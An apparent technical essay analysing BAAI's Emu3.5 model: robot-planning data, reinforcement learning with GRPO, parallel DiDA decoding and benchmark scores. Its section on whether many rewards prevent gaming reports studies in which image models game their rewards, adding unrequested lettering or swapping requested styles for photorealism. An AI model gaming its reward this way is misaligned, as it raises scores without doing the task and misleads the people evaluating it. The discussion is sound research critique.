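For embodied manipulation, which involves acting on objects, BAAI's team divides a long task into subtasks, each with a short instruction and one keyframe that shows the scene when the subtask is complete. In the notation of *Emu3.5*, $L$ is the overall instruction, $l_i$ is the instruction for subtask $i$, and $o_{t_i}$ is the image at time $t_i$, when that subtask ends. Cloth folding is one of the report's examples, but the wording of the steps below is invented.

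| Subtask | Instruction $l_i$ | Keyframe $o_{t_i}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $L$: "Fold the T-shirt" | The shirt lies flat on the table |
| 1 | "Fold the left sleeve inwards" | The left sleeve lies across the body |
| 2 | "Fold the right sleeve inwards" | Both sleeves lie across the body |
| 3 | "Fold the bottom edge up to the collar" | The shirt is half as long |
| 4 | "Move the shirt to the side of the table" | The folded shirt is at the side |

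The model receives the first row and predicts the rest in order. Since it still works by next-token prediction, the probability of the whole chain is a product with two factors for each subtask:

$$p(l_1, o_{t_1}, \dots, l_N, o_{t_N} \mid L, o_{t_0}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(l_i \mid h_i)\; p(o_{t_i} \mid l_i, h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is everything before subtask $i$, including the starting image $o_{t_0}$. The first factor is planning, or choosing what to do next. The second is world modelling in the narrower sense, with $l_i$ as the action. This task fits that definition best of all the fine-tuning tasks.

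The output doesn't specify how far the gripper should close or what path the arm should take, so a robot would need a separate controller to carry out "fold the left sleeve inwards". The code on BAAI's *Emu3.5* model page labels the task "vla", a common abbreviation for vision-language-action models, which normally output robot commands, but Emu3.5 outputs text and pictures here, as it does for every other task.

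Of the 973,000 robot samples, 920,000 come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of recordings from many robotics laboratories. Another 40,000 come from AgiBot World, a large public dataset of robot manipulation, and BAAI recorded the remaining 13,000 itself with a Songling Aloha robot. People marked the subtask boundaries in the AgiBot World samples and BAAI's own recordings. For Open X-Embodiment, a program picked out frames where the motion or the gripper changed noticeably, and Qwen2.5-VL merged them into segments and described each one. Software therefore labelled about 95% of the samples, and BAAI gives no error rate for these labels.

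The team also started some sequences partway through a task, for example with one sleeve already folded, so that the model would learn to continue from any point. It hoped that this would also teach the model to recover from mistakes. I expect this to work only partly, because collections of robot demonstrations mostly show successful attempts, and an intermediate step in a successful attempt is different from a mistake, such as a sleeve that has slipped out of the gripper and bunched up.

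### Written reasoning before the images

BAAI added written reasoning, or chain-of-thought, to several of these tasks. A global chain-of-thought outlines the whole sequence, and an image-level one describes what a single picture should contain. Stories and guides have both kinds, while the exploration data has only the image-level kind. For the kale question, the global text might list the stages from loosening the soil to harvest, and the text for the second picture might specify shallow furrows, seeds an inch or two apart, and the same garden bed as before. In the output format on the model page, the global reasoning has its own file, and each image can have a separate reasoning file.

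Once the plan is in the sequence, each later picture can depend on it directly, and the team says this reduces the tendency to lose track in long outputs. Qwen models wrote the image-level text from the finished training examples, so much of it describes the coming picture in detail. This text probably helps because Emu3 drew better from long descriptions than from short ones, and Emu3.5 now writes a long description for itself. BAAI has not published results without the reasoning, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

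### Reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, other programs score them, and training raises the probability of those with high scores. BAAI's reward system has two parts:

- General rewards apply to most tasks. They include the similarity of picture and prompt according to CLIP, a check by a vision-language model that the picture matches the prompt, and a score for visual appeal.
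- Task-specific rewards depend on the request. For lettering, text recognition software checks the words and the layout. For edited photos of people, face recognition checks that the person is still the same. For stories and similar tasks, a vision-language model judges consistency.

The team scaled each reward to a range of 1 to 10 before combining them. It used about 10,000 prompts for each task, plus 1,000 samples of human feedback.

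The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. For each prompt, Emu3.5 produces eight responses. GRPO compares the reward $r_i$ of each response with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

$A_i$ is called the advantage, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. An older approach trains a second network to estimate the expected reward for each prompt, while GRPO uses the group's average instead.

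In an invented example, the prompt asks for a café sign with certain words. The example uses only two rewards and takes their plain average, although BAAI does not specify how it combined its rewards.

| Picture | Visual appeal | Text accuracy | Average reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
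| 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 4 | 7 | +1.0 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | +2.0 |

The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. Picture 8 is good in both respects, and training reinforces it most. Training also reinforces picture 7, which is beautiful but misspelled, over picture 5, which has better text. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so in a long illustrated story tens of thousands of tokens share one value, including those of any picture that went wrong.

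Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts whose responses score almost the same, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If seven pictures score 6.0 and one scores 6.1, the last one has an advantage of about 2.6, higher than picture 8's in the table, even though a difference of 0.1 from an automatic scorer may well be noise.

The common 1-to-10 scale also balances the rewards less than it seems to, because GRPO responds to differences within a group of eight pictures. If text accuracy varies by five points within a group and CLIP similarity by a fifth of a point, text accuracy will account for almost all of the difference in the pictures' total rewards.

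After the joint training, the team ran a separate stage on single images, with 58,000 more any-to-image instructions and 50,000 more text-to-image samples. This stage may have produced Emu3.5-Image, a second set of weights. The *Emu3.5* model page recommends Emu3.5-Image for single images and the main model for mixed text and images. Users who want the best results on every task need both, although the report's introduction describes "a single 32B unified model".

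### Do many rewards prevent gaming?

The average reward rose steadily during the joint training, from about 4.5 to over 7.1. BAAI's team interprets this as a sign that the system balances its objectives. It also says that having many rewards "naturally avoids hacking into a single reward". Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better.

The curve can't support that claim. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines the problem in image generation as reward scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse, so the reward would rise with or without gaming. The curve is also an average, so a larger rise in one reward could hide a fall in another, as with picture 7.

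There is a reasonable argument behind the claim, and some evidence for it. A trick that pleases one scorer may displease another, which makes the trick less profitable. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Janus-Pro, which generates images from tokens as Emu3.5 does. They trained it with a reward that predicts human preference, with an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present, and with both. GPT-4o then scored the results on a separate benchmark. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter version:

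| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Preference | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Preference and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| Preference, detector and artifact check | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

With the preference reward alone, the pictures became more attractive but less realistic, and matched their prompts less well. Adding the detector reversed both losses, so BAAI is right that combining rewards helps. But distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared with every combination of the existing rewards, because none of them reliably penalised these flaws. Hong and colleagues checked this with 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one visibly flawed. The preference reward scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance, and a widely used aesthetic score in only 42%. When they added a reward designed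 to detect such flaws, realism rose considerably and visual appeal fell (last row of the table).

Adding rewards protects only the qualities that at least one reward measures. BAAI's general rewards are broadly the same types as those in this experiment. Its vision-language models may detect flaws better, but the report doesn't name these models or test how well they detect flaws.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses several rewards to counter gaming, after finding that a common alternative, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, mostly just delays gaming. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for preference, faithfulness to the prompt and keeping to its constraints. An audit of 205 of its failures still found the model gaming the rewards in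 two recurring ways, by adding garbled or unrequested lettering and by replacing requested art styles with cinematic photorealism. The team then had to add detectors for both. BAAI's lettering reward is for text rendering tasks, so it might not penalise stray words in other pictures.

Emu3.5 quite possibly has no serious problem with gaming the reward, since its strong final benchmark scores would be surprising if gaming had badly damaged it. But on the English part of OneIG-Bench, an image benchmark, it ties for the lowest diversity score of the 15 models in BAAI's comparison, and training too hard on a reward is known to reduce variety. BAAI doesn't give the score from before reinforcement learning, so the cause could equally be the fine-tuning data.

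## Measurements of speed: generating an image's tokens in parallel

Emu3.5 needs 4,096 tokens for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. In BAAI's plain implementation, producing them one at a time took 512 seconds, or an eighth of a second per token. At that rate, a guide with ten pictures of 720 by 720 pixels would take over 40 minutes. To speed this up, BAAI used Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA), a short period of extra training that lets the model produce all of an image's tokens in parallel. According to the abstract of *Emu3.5*, this makes image generation about 20 times faster "without sacrificing performance". BAAI's measurements roughly support that, but BAAI had not released the adapted model by August 2026, so nobody outside BAAI could check them.

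### Why one token at a time is slow

Most of the time spent generating an image goes into moving data rather than arithmetic. For every new token, the processor has to read the whole model from memory (about 68 gigabytes), plus stored results for the earlier tokens. Computing a few more tokens in the same pass adds little time. *ScanAR*, a study from Xiaomi Robotics (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that one pass through Emu3.5-Image took about 61 milliseconds for a single token and 74 milliseconds for 32 tokens.

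Sampling many tokens at once can produce images whose parts don't match. Suppose an image has two patches that should be either both red or both blue, with equal probability. Each patch on its own has a 50% chance of being red, so sampling the two independently gives a mismatched image half the time. Next-token prediction avoids this because once the first patch is red, the model gives red a high probability for the second. A parallel method needs another way to make the patches agree, and DiDA does this by revising the whole image several times.

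### How the adaptation works

BAAI's report describes DiDA only in outline and refers to earlier work for the method. The closest earlier work is *Uniform Discrete Diffusion with Metric Path for Video Generation*, by Deng, Pan and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on DiDA. Their generator starts with a random codebook entry at every position. At each step, the network predicts the correct token for all positions, and the sampler moves the image part of the way towards that prediction. A token can change again at any later step, so the two mismatched patches can still be corrected. Deng and colleagues use 25 steps per image by default. BAAI doesn't say how many DiDA uses.

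To train such a network, they take a finished image and add noise by replacing tokens. The probability that token $x$ takes the place of the correct token $x_1$ depends on the distance $d$ between their codebook vectors:

$$p_t(x \mid x_1) = \frac{\exp(-\beta_t\, d(x, x_1))}{\sum_k \exp(-\beta_t\, d(k, x_1))}, \qquad \beta_t = c\left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The variable $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished image). For a tokenizer of the same type and codebook size as Emu3.5's, Deng and colleagues chose $c = 6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The example below applies the formula to an invented codebook with three entries: the correct red, a similar red at distance 0.2, and a blue at distance 1.

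| $t$ | $\beta_t$ | Correct red | Similar red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 55.4% | 37.1% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 76.7% | 23.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

Blue disappears long before the similar red does. Generation follows the same path, so it settles the general layout before the fine detail. The loss is still the negative log probability of the correct token, but at each position the network now predicts that position's token instead of the next one.

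DiDA applies this to a model that already generates images well, in sequences that also contain text. The training has four parts:

1. BAAI builds a "self-distillation" dataset of captioned images and mixed sequences, which means that Emu3.5's own outputs serve as the examples. The model therefore has to learn a new way of producing its usual pictures, and doesn't have to learn new pictures. With some of the earlier fine-tuning data, the total is a few billion tokens, well under 0.1% of the amount used in pre-training.
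2. Each image in a sequence gets a noisy copy.
3. An attention mask controls which tokens the network can use when it processes each position.
4. The network learns to recover the original tokens from the noisy copy.

The mask below follows BAAI's rules for a sequence containing the word "red", then a picture made of visual tokens 417 and 902, then the word "square", with the noisy copy of the picture placed before the clean one. Each row is a token the network is processing, and the ticks mark the tokens it can attend to.

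| | "red" | noisy 1 | noisy 2 | 417 | 902 | "square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | ✓ | | | | | |
| noisy 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| noisy 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| 417 | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| 902 | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| "square" | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The two noisy tokens attend to each other, so the network can make them consistent. They can't attend to 417 and 902, since that would reveal the answer. The word "square" attends to the clean picture, as in ordinary next-token prediction, and not to the noisy one.

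When the adapted model generates a story, it writes the text one token at a time. When it reaches an image, it fills all the image's positions with noise and refines them together over several steps. It then continues with the text, using the finished image as context.

### BAAI's timings

BAAI timed text-to-image generation with a plain implementation and with FlagScale, its own optimised software. FlagScale stores numbers in 8 bits and can divide the work among several processors (BAAI describes a setup with four).

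| Model | Image size | Tokens | Plain | FlagScale | GenEval | DPG-Bench | GEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, token by token | 720 × 720 | 8,100 | 260 s | 68 s | 0.66 | 80.60 | – |
| Emu3.5, token by token | 1024 × 1024 | 4,096 | 512 s | 120 s | 0.86 | 88.26 | 7.59 |
| Emu3.5 with DiDA | 1024 × 1024 | 4,096 | 22 s | 10 s | 0.86 | 87.46 | 7.56 |

DiDA is about 23 times faster than token-by-token generation in the plain implementation and 12 times faster on FlagScale. I think 12 is the more useful number, because anyone who cares about speed will already be using optimised software. FlagScale alone makes token-by-token generation 4.3 times faster. Together, DiDA and FlagScale reduce the generation time from 512 seconds to 10, a factor of 51.

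If DiDA takes about 25 steps, it needs about 160 times fewer steps than token-by-token generation. The time falls much less because each step processes all 4,096 tokens, enough that the time spent on arithmetic is no longer negligible.

The first two rows of the table also show the effect of the new tokenizer. Emu3.5 takes almost four times as long per token as Emu3, as expected from its size, but its tokenizer uses a quarter as many tokens for the same picture. In the plain implementation, an image of 720 by 720 pixels would take Emu3.5 about 253 seconds, compared with 260 for Emu3.

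"Without sacrificing performance" is a slight overstatement. The GenEval score is unchanged to two decimal places, but the score on DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts, falls by 0.8 points, about a tenth of the improvement from Emu3 to Emu3.5. The score on GEdit, an image-editing test scored out of 10, falls by 0.03. That was Emu3.5's entire lead over the next best model in BAAI's GEdit comparison, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, so the fast version only ties with it. Most users would accept these losses for a twelvefold speed-up.

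A larger gap in BAAI's testing is that none of these three benchmarks focuses on lettering, where one wrong token can spoil a word, or involves a sequence of several pictures. BAAI obtained most of its other published scores with the slow model, before DiDA. The report's introduction calls Emu3.5 the first autoregressive model to rival closed diffusion models in both speed and quality, but the evidence for quality comes mainly from the slow model, while the evidence for speed comes from the DiDA version. The speed comparison also lacks a measured time for any diffusion model.

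### What users can run

According to BAAI's *Emu3.5* model card, both released models are "pure next-token predictors without DiDA acceleration" and may take several minutes to generate an image. BAAI promises to release the DiDA weights later.

In the meantime, users can run Emu3.5 faster with vLLM, a widely used open program for running language models. In November 2025 BAAI released code for this, which requires its patches to vLLM 0.11.0. BAAI says generation is 4 to 5 times faster this way, about the same gain as FlagScale gives without DiDA. An outside toolkit also runs the model on vLLM 0.11.0, using two 80-gigabyte A100 processors, according to its *Emu3.5* page. It supports image generation and understanding but not editing.

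### Faster decoding from other groups

Other researchers, working without the DiDA weights, have developed their own parallel methods for Emu3.5-Image. Two of these reach speed-ups similar to DiDA's with far less training, about 80 million tokens each. Both were tested on images of 512 by 512 pixels, each represented by a grid of 32 by 32 tokens.

*FlashAR* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) generates the grid one diagonal at a time. The original output layer predicts the token to the right of each known token, a new branch predicts the token below, and a small learned component weights the two predictions. A 32 × 32 grid has 63 diagonals, so the model needs 63 steps instead of 1,024.

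Qu and colleagues' method, ScanAR, generates an image row by row. The model generates the first row normally, in 32 steps. One more step reprocesses that row so that all its tokens can attend to each other, and then each of the other 31 rows takes a single step, for a total of 64 steps. The model predicts each token in these later rows from the one directly above it, which requires no new parameters.

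| Method | Seconds before | Seconds after | Speed-up | GenEval before | GenEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAR | 103.57 | 7.95 | 13.0× | 80.48 | 80.17 |
| ScanAR | 64.60 | 4.69 | 13.8× | 80.48 | 82.36 |
| Block diffusion (Qu and colleagues' figures) | 64.60 | 6.17 | 10.5× | 80.48 | 73.83 |

ScanAR's higher GenEval score comes mostly from its training data. Qu and colleagues trained the ordinary token-by-token model on the same data and got 82.01, with a spread of 0.85 over five runs, so the two models score about the same overall. But on prompts that ask for two objects, the score fell from 94.95 to 87.88, while the ordinary model with the same training scored 92.22. This may be because ScanAR samples the tokens within a row independently, as in the example of the two patches, and never revises them.

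Zhou and colleagues present block diffusion as the method that Emu3.5 adopted, but they tested their own reproduction of it, trained on the same 80 million tokens as FlashAR. It did poorly, and they argue that a diffusion objective changes the structure the model learned in pre-training and often harms fine consistency. BAAI used dozens of times more data, and its GenEval score didn't fall. Most likely, converting a next-token model to diffusion works but takes more training than the methods that stay closer to the original task.

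The times before acceleration also differ a lot, even for the same model and image size. Zhou and colleagues measured 189 seconds with one setup and 104 with another. Both used classifier-free guidance, a common technique that needs the model's results with and without the prompt for each token. The slower setup ran the model separately for each result, and the faster one combined the two runs. Zhou and colleagues used the faster time as their baseline and reported a 13-fold speed-up. With the slower time, they could have reported a 24-fold speed-up. BAAI had much the same choice, between 23-fold and 12-fold.

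These figures are also for one request at a time. A busy service can process many users' images together, so they already share each read of the model. With 64 simultaneous requests, ScanAR took 1.15 seconds per image on one processor, but Qu and colleagues give no figure for token-by-token generation under the same load. I expect ScanAR's advantage to be smaller under that load.

Speculative decoding is an alternative that needs no retraining. It guesses several tokens ahead, has the model check them all in one pass, and keeps those the model accepts. *SJD++* (2025) applied a version of this to the older Emu3, with good image quality and fewer steps. *PathRelax* (2026) found that SJD++ reduced Emu3's time per image from 391 seconds to 130. PathRelax's own method took 98 seconds, but scored lower on all three quality measures. These three- to fourfold speedups are useful but well short of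 what retraining achieves.

Parallel decoding has been tested less on long sequences of pictures and text, the use most specific to Emu3.5. Qu and colleagues tried it on Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, a model with the same layer count and width as Emu3.5. On 80 robot planning tasks, the time per image fell from 57.3 to 5.2 seconds, and the outputs remained complete and in the right order. The pictures resembled the starting scene slightly less (0.577 against 0.616 on a similarity score). In a separate video test, the amount of motion fell from 73.1 to 67.6. The fast and slow versions had different additional training, so the decoding may not have caused all of these changes.

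### Diffusion decoders for sharper images and video

Emu3.5 can also use diffusion after it has generated the tokens, in an optional decoder that turns them into an image. BAAI trained this decoder starting from Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, an open image generator. The decoder produces more readable lettering than the standard one and doubles the resolution, to as much as about 2,000 pixels on a side. Further training cut the number of diffusion steps from 50 to 4, which made it about ten times faster.

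On general images, the diffusion decoder is slightly less faithful to the original, with a reconstruction error (rFID) of 0.49 against 0.42 for the other decoder. BAAI says the diffusion decoder also improves faces, but the face similarity score is 0.22 with either decoder. One would expect this from a network that fills in plausible detail, which makes a face look sharper but not necessarily more like the real one.

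A second optional decoder turns keyframes into continuous video. BAAI built it from Wan2.2 5B, an open video diffusion model. It takes the keyframes' tokens, a mask marking which frames they belong to, and optionally text describing what happens in between. BAAI trained it first on one-second clips and then on clips of two to five seconds, about the usual gap between keyframes in Emu3.5's training data.

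The video decoder, not Emu3.5, generates the motion between keyframes. It is given both the starting and ending keyframes, so it only has to connect two pictures, which is easier than predicting what happens next. Smooth, realistic motion in the finished video is therefore evidence about the decoder (and Wan2.2) more than evidence that Emu3.5 is a world model. BAAI's report has no benchmark results for this decoder.

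### How much is still next-token prediction?

| Output | How Emu3.5 produces it |
|---|---|
| Text | Next-token prediction |
| Images, released version | Next-token prediction, then the standard decoder |
| Images, fast version | Discrete diffusion in the adapted main model |
| Images at double resolution | Either of the above, then a separate diffusion decoder |
| Continuous video | Keyframes from the main model, then a separate diffusion decoder |

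"Next-token prediction only" describes the main model's pre-training and supervised fine-tuning but not the whole system, since fast images and continuous video both depend on diffusion. Emu3 relied more fully on next-token prediction, using it to generate the tokens for every frame of its short videos.

BAAI replies that DiDA is a lightweight adaptation that leaves text generation unchanged, and it presents the easy conversion as a finding in favour of next-token training. The claim that the adaptation is lightweight is convincing. A few billion tokens can't have added much knowledge of the world compared with nearly 14 trillion, so almost all of the fast version's knowledge must come from next-token prediction. But the conversion also weakens Huang Tiejun's objection that diffusion produces realistic surfaces without modelling the relations between things. DiDA lost 0.8 points on a benchmark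 of long, detailed prompts, and the loss should have been larger if the fault lay in diffusion itself.

The claim that the adaptation leaves text unaffected is less certain. The mask ensures that the model still generates text one token at a time without attending to noise. The words themselves could change, because the same network predicts both text and images and the extra training presumably changes its weights. Any effect is probably small, but BAAI reports no text scores for the adapted model.

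## Benchmark results in image generation and editing

In BAAI's October 2025 tests, Emu3.5 scored far above Emu3 and about level with the best image models of the time, with a clear lead in rendering text. Outside tests mostly support the results for generation and editing. They also gave Emu3.5 very low scores for understanding images, an ability BAAI's experiments don't cover.

### The gain over Emu3

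BAAI reports that from Emu3 to Emu3.5, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.86 on GenEval and from 80.60 to 88.26 on DPG-Bench. GenEval uses 553 short prompts. As Kamath, Chang and colleagues explain in *GenEval 2* (2025), an object detector looks for the objects in each picture, CLIP identifies their colours, and the software works out their positions from the boxes around them. DPG-Bench uses longer prompts, and a vision-language model answers questions about whether each picture matches its prompt.

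The outside test that covers the most ground is by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TorchUMM*, who ran 15 open models, including both versions of Emu, through the same software. Their GenEval scores show where the gain lies:

| GenEval category | Emu3 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 94.7 | 100 |
| Two objects | 55.8 | 93.9 |
| Counting | 30.0 | 49.1 |
| Colour | 76.1 | 91.5 |
| Position | 8.5 | 85.5 |
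| Colours of two objects | 9.5 | 71.0 |
| Overall | 45.8 | 81.8 |

Emu3 could draw a dog but could hardly ever place it to the left of a chair. Emu3.5 usually can, though it still counts objects poorly. The overall gain is larger than in BAAI's figures, partly because BAAI's score of 0.66 for Emu3 comes from the test with rewritten prompts.

BAAI changed the tokenizer, training data, starting point and tuning at the same time as it enlarged the network, so the larger network may not explain the gain. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that size isn't the main factor. Ovis-U1, with 3.6 billion parameters, scored 90.1 on GenEval, and 93.8 on counting. Extra training alone can also change the score a lot. The RecA method raised Bagel, another open model, from 78.8 to 83.1 without making it larger. Emu3.5's reinforcement learning rewarded pictures that matched their prompts, so it could account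 for a good part of the rise.

### GenEval's errors

A score of 0.86 is also close to the most that GenEval can usefully measure, because its detector was trained on ordinary photographs and often fails on images that look different. *Echo-4o* (2025) gives the example of a green hotdog, which the detector tends to reject even when the image is correct.

Kamath and colleagues measured how far GenEval's scoring differs from people's by collecting over 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight models. The older SDXL scored 53.5 on GenEval and 56.6 with human judges, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4 and 93.1. With rewritten prompts, Qwen-Image led Gemini by five points on GenEval (87.2 against 82.1), but Gemini led by two points with human judges (96.7 against 94.8). In a later check, described in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and judged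 190 of them correct.

GenEval's scores are inaccurate enough that small differences between Emu3.5 and its rivals mean very little. The rise from Emu3 to Emu3.5 is much too large to be explained by this inaccuracy. GenEval underrates recent models more than older ones, so it probably understates the improvement.

DPG-Bench also separates the top models poorly. *Context Unrolling in Omni Models* (2026) reports that two open image generators, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, score 88.3 and 88.1 on DPG-Bench but are 11 points apart on GenEval 2, the harder replacement for GenEval that Kamath and colleagues designed. Emu3.5's DPG-Bench score of 88.3 puts it in the leading group but is weak evidence of its rank within that group.

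### Text inside images

Emu3.5's clearest lead over its late-2025 rivals was in rendering text in images. The benchmarks below use software to read the text in each image and compare it with the text requested in the prompt. BAAI reported all the scores.

| Benchmark | Emu3.5 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| CVTG-2K, word accuracy | 0.912 | 0.857 (GPT-Image-1) |
| LeX-Bench, hard prompts, recall | 0.87 | 0.77 (Seedream 3.0) |
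| LongText-Bench, English | 0.976 | 0.956 (GPT-Image-1) |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese | 0.928 | 0.946 (Qwen-Image) |
| OneIG-Bench, English text | 0.994 | 0.894 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) |
| OneIG-Bench, Chinese text | 0.941 | 0.963 (Qwen-Image) |

CVTG-2K has 2,000 prompts, each asking for two to five separate pieces of English text, such as a shop sign, a poster and a label in one scene. Emu3.5's accuracy is 0.91 with either two or five pieces, while GPT-Image-1's falls from 0.88 to 0.82. In Chinese, Emu3.5 is slightly behind Qwen-Image on both benchmarks.

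BAAI's reinforcement learning used text recognition software as a reward, so the model was trained on much the same kind of test as the text-rendering benchmarks. This overlap matters less for lettering than it would for beauty, because people can usually read the words that software can. The scores measure legibility and spelling, so unattractive lettering could still get a perfect score.

Text rendering also explains much of Emu3.5's success on broader tests. OneIG-Bench averages scores for prompt matching, text rendering, reasoning, style and diversity. On the English part, Emu3.5 came first with 0.564, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with 0.550. Without the text score, Gemini would lead by 0.464 to 0.456.

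On TIIF-Bench, which tests how well a model follows complex instructions, Emu3.5 and GPT-Image-1 are practically tied overall. Emu3.5 scored 89.5 with short prompts and 88.2 with long ones, compared with 89.2 and 88.3 for GPT-Image-1. With short prompts, Emu3.5 scored higher for text (100 against 90) but lower on basic prompts that require reasoning (81 against 96).

Emu3.5's low diversity score on OneIG-Bench (0.151, the same as GPT-Image-1's) is a weakness. The score measures how much the pictures for one prompt differ from each other, so someone who asks Emu3.5 for ten versions of a logo may get ten rather similar ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored higher (0.182) while matching its prompts almost as well as Emu3.5. A high score isn't always good, though, because pictures that miss the prompt in different ways also count as diverse. Janus-Pro had the highest diversity score (0.365) and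 the lowest overall result.

### Editing and reference images

Three of the four benchmarks BAAI used for any-to-image tasks rely on OpenAI models as judges. ImgEdit has 737 edits, such as adding an object or changing the background, which GPT-4.1 grades out of 5. GEdit-Bench has 606 edits, which GPT-4o grades out of 10. OmniContext has 400 tasks, also graded by GPT-4.1, in which the model must put a given person or object into a new picture. The fourth benchmark, ICE-Bench, has 6,538 samples in 31 tasks and combines scores from open models with direct measurements of the pixels.

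| Benchmark | Emu3.5 | Next best | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgEdit | 4.41 | 4.35 (Qwen-Image-Edit-2509) | 4.28 |
| GEdit-Bench, English | 7.59 | 7.56 (Qwen-Image-Edit) | 7.10 |
| OmniContext | 8.82 | 8.80 (GPT-4o) | 7.84 |
| ICE-Bench | 0.637 | 0.631 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) | 0.631 |

Emu3.5 is first on all four, but the leads are tiny. On GEdit-Bench, it leads Qwen-Image-Edit by 0.03. If the grades for individual edits have a standard deviation of about two points, which is a guess, the average over 606 edits has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{606} \approx 0.08$, which is larger than the lead.

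The detailed scores suggest that Emu3.5 has few bad failures. On ImgEdit, it is best at only one of the nine types of edit, replacing an object, but is close to the best on most of the others. On GEdit-Bench, it is slightly behind Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 on following the instruction and Gemini on how natural the result looks. The overall grade for each edit is the geometric mean of these two scores, which penalises uneven results. An edit graded 10 and 2 gets 4.5 overall, while one graded 6 and 6 gets 6. A model can therefore come first overall without leading on either score, by avoiding edits that are good in one respect and bad in the other.

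ICE-Bench exposes the weaknesses best, though BAAI ran only three rival systems on it.

| ICE-Bench task | Emu3.5 | Best of the three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| New picture of a given face | 0.573 | 0.617 |
| New picture in a given style | 0.522 | 0.603 |
| Face swap | 0.528 | 0.595 |
| Text to image | 0.637 | 0.652 |
| Generation from a pose, outline or depth map, and similar tasks | 0.662 | 0.627 |
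| Restyling a picture to match another | 0.606 | 0.515 |

BAAI acknowledges the problems with faces and reference styles. It doesn't mention that Emu3.5 also came last of the four at plain text-to-image generation, by a small margin.

Emu3.5 probably has trouble with faces because its tokenizer preserves them poorly, and the transformer can't copy features that the tokens have lost. The OmniContext results are consistent with this explanation. Emu3.5 scores higher than GPT-4o when reproducing a single object (9.46 to 9.01) but lower when reproducing a single character (8.72 to 8.90).

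Emu3.5 has a higher overall score than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in every comparison, but the abstract's description of it as only "comparable" seems about right given how the judges work.

### How far to trust a model as judge

A vision-language model can grade thousands of pictures in a consistent format, but its individual grades are less reliable than a person's. In tests for *UniGenBench++* (2025), human annotators agreed with the consensus of other people about 95% of the time, while the benchmark's offline model judge did so about 83% of the time. The ranking of the image generators still stayed consistent with a judge from a different model family, because many of the errors cancel out over a large set of pictures.

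A grade of 8.11 may not capture what a careful person would notice, and a judge model's errors don't cancel out if they all go in one direction. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) tested several model-based scoring methods on ranking pictures by how badly they depart from their prompts. On the harder errors, the methods weren't significantly better than a simple CLIP similarity score. One of them was VIEScore, the source of GEdit-Bench's two component scores according to *EditMGT* (2025). Judge models have improved since the 2024 test, so its result may be out of date.

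The judge also affects the size of the gaps. BAAI used GPT-4.1 to judge ImgEdit and found Emu3.5 1.21 points ahead of Bagel. Luo and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B and found a gap of 0.53 points. Emu3.5 clearly beats Bagel with either judge, but its 0.06-point lead over Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 could easily disappear with another one.

The use of AI models as judges may also have biased BAAI's scores. Some of the rewards in Emu3.5's reinforcement learning came from vision-language models, so it was trained partly to score well with this type of judge. On OmniContext, an OpenAI model graded images from GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, which might have favoured GPT-4o. The two effects would shift the comparison in opposite directions on that benchmark, and no one has measured either.

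### Outside tests of generation and editing

Luo and colleagues' results agree with BAAI's on most points and disagree sharply on one.

| Benchmark | BAAI | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 86 | 81.8 |
| DPG-Bench | 88.3 | 72.5 |
| GEdit-Bench, English | 7.59 | 7.56 |
| ImgEdit | 4.41 | 4.24 |

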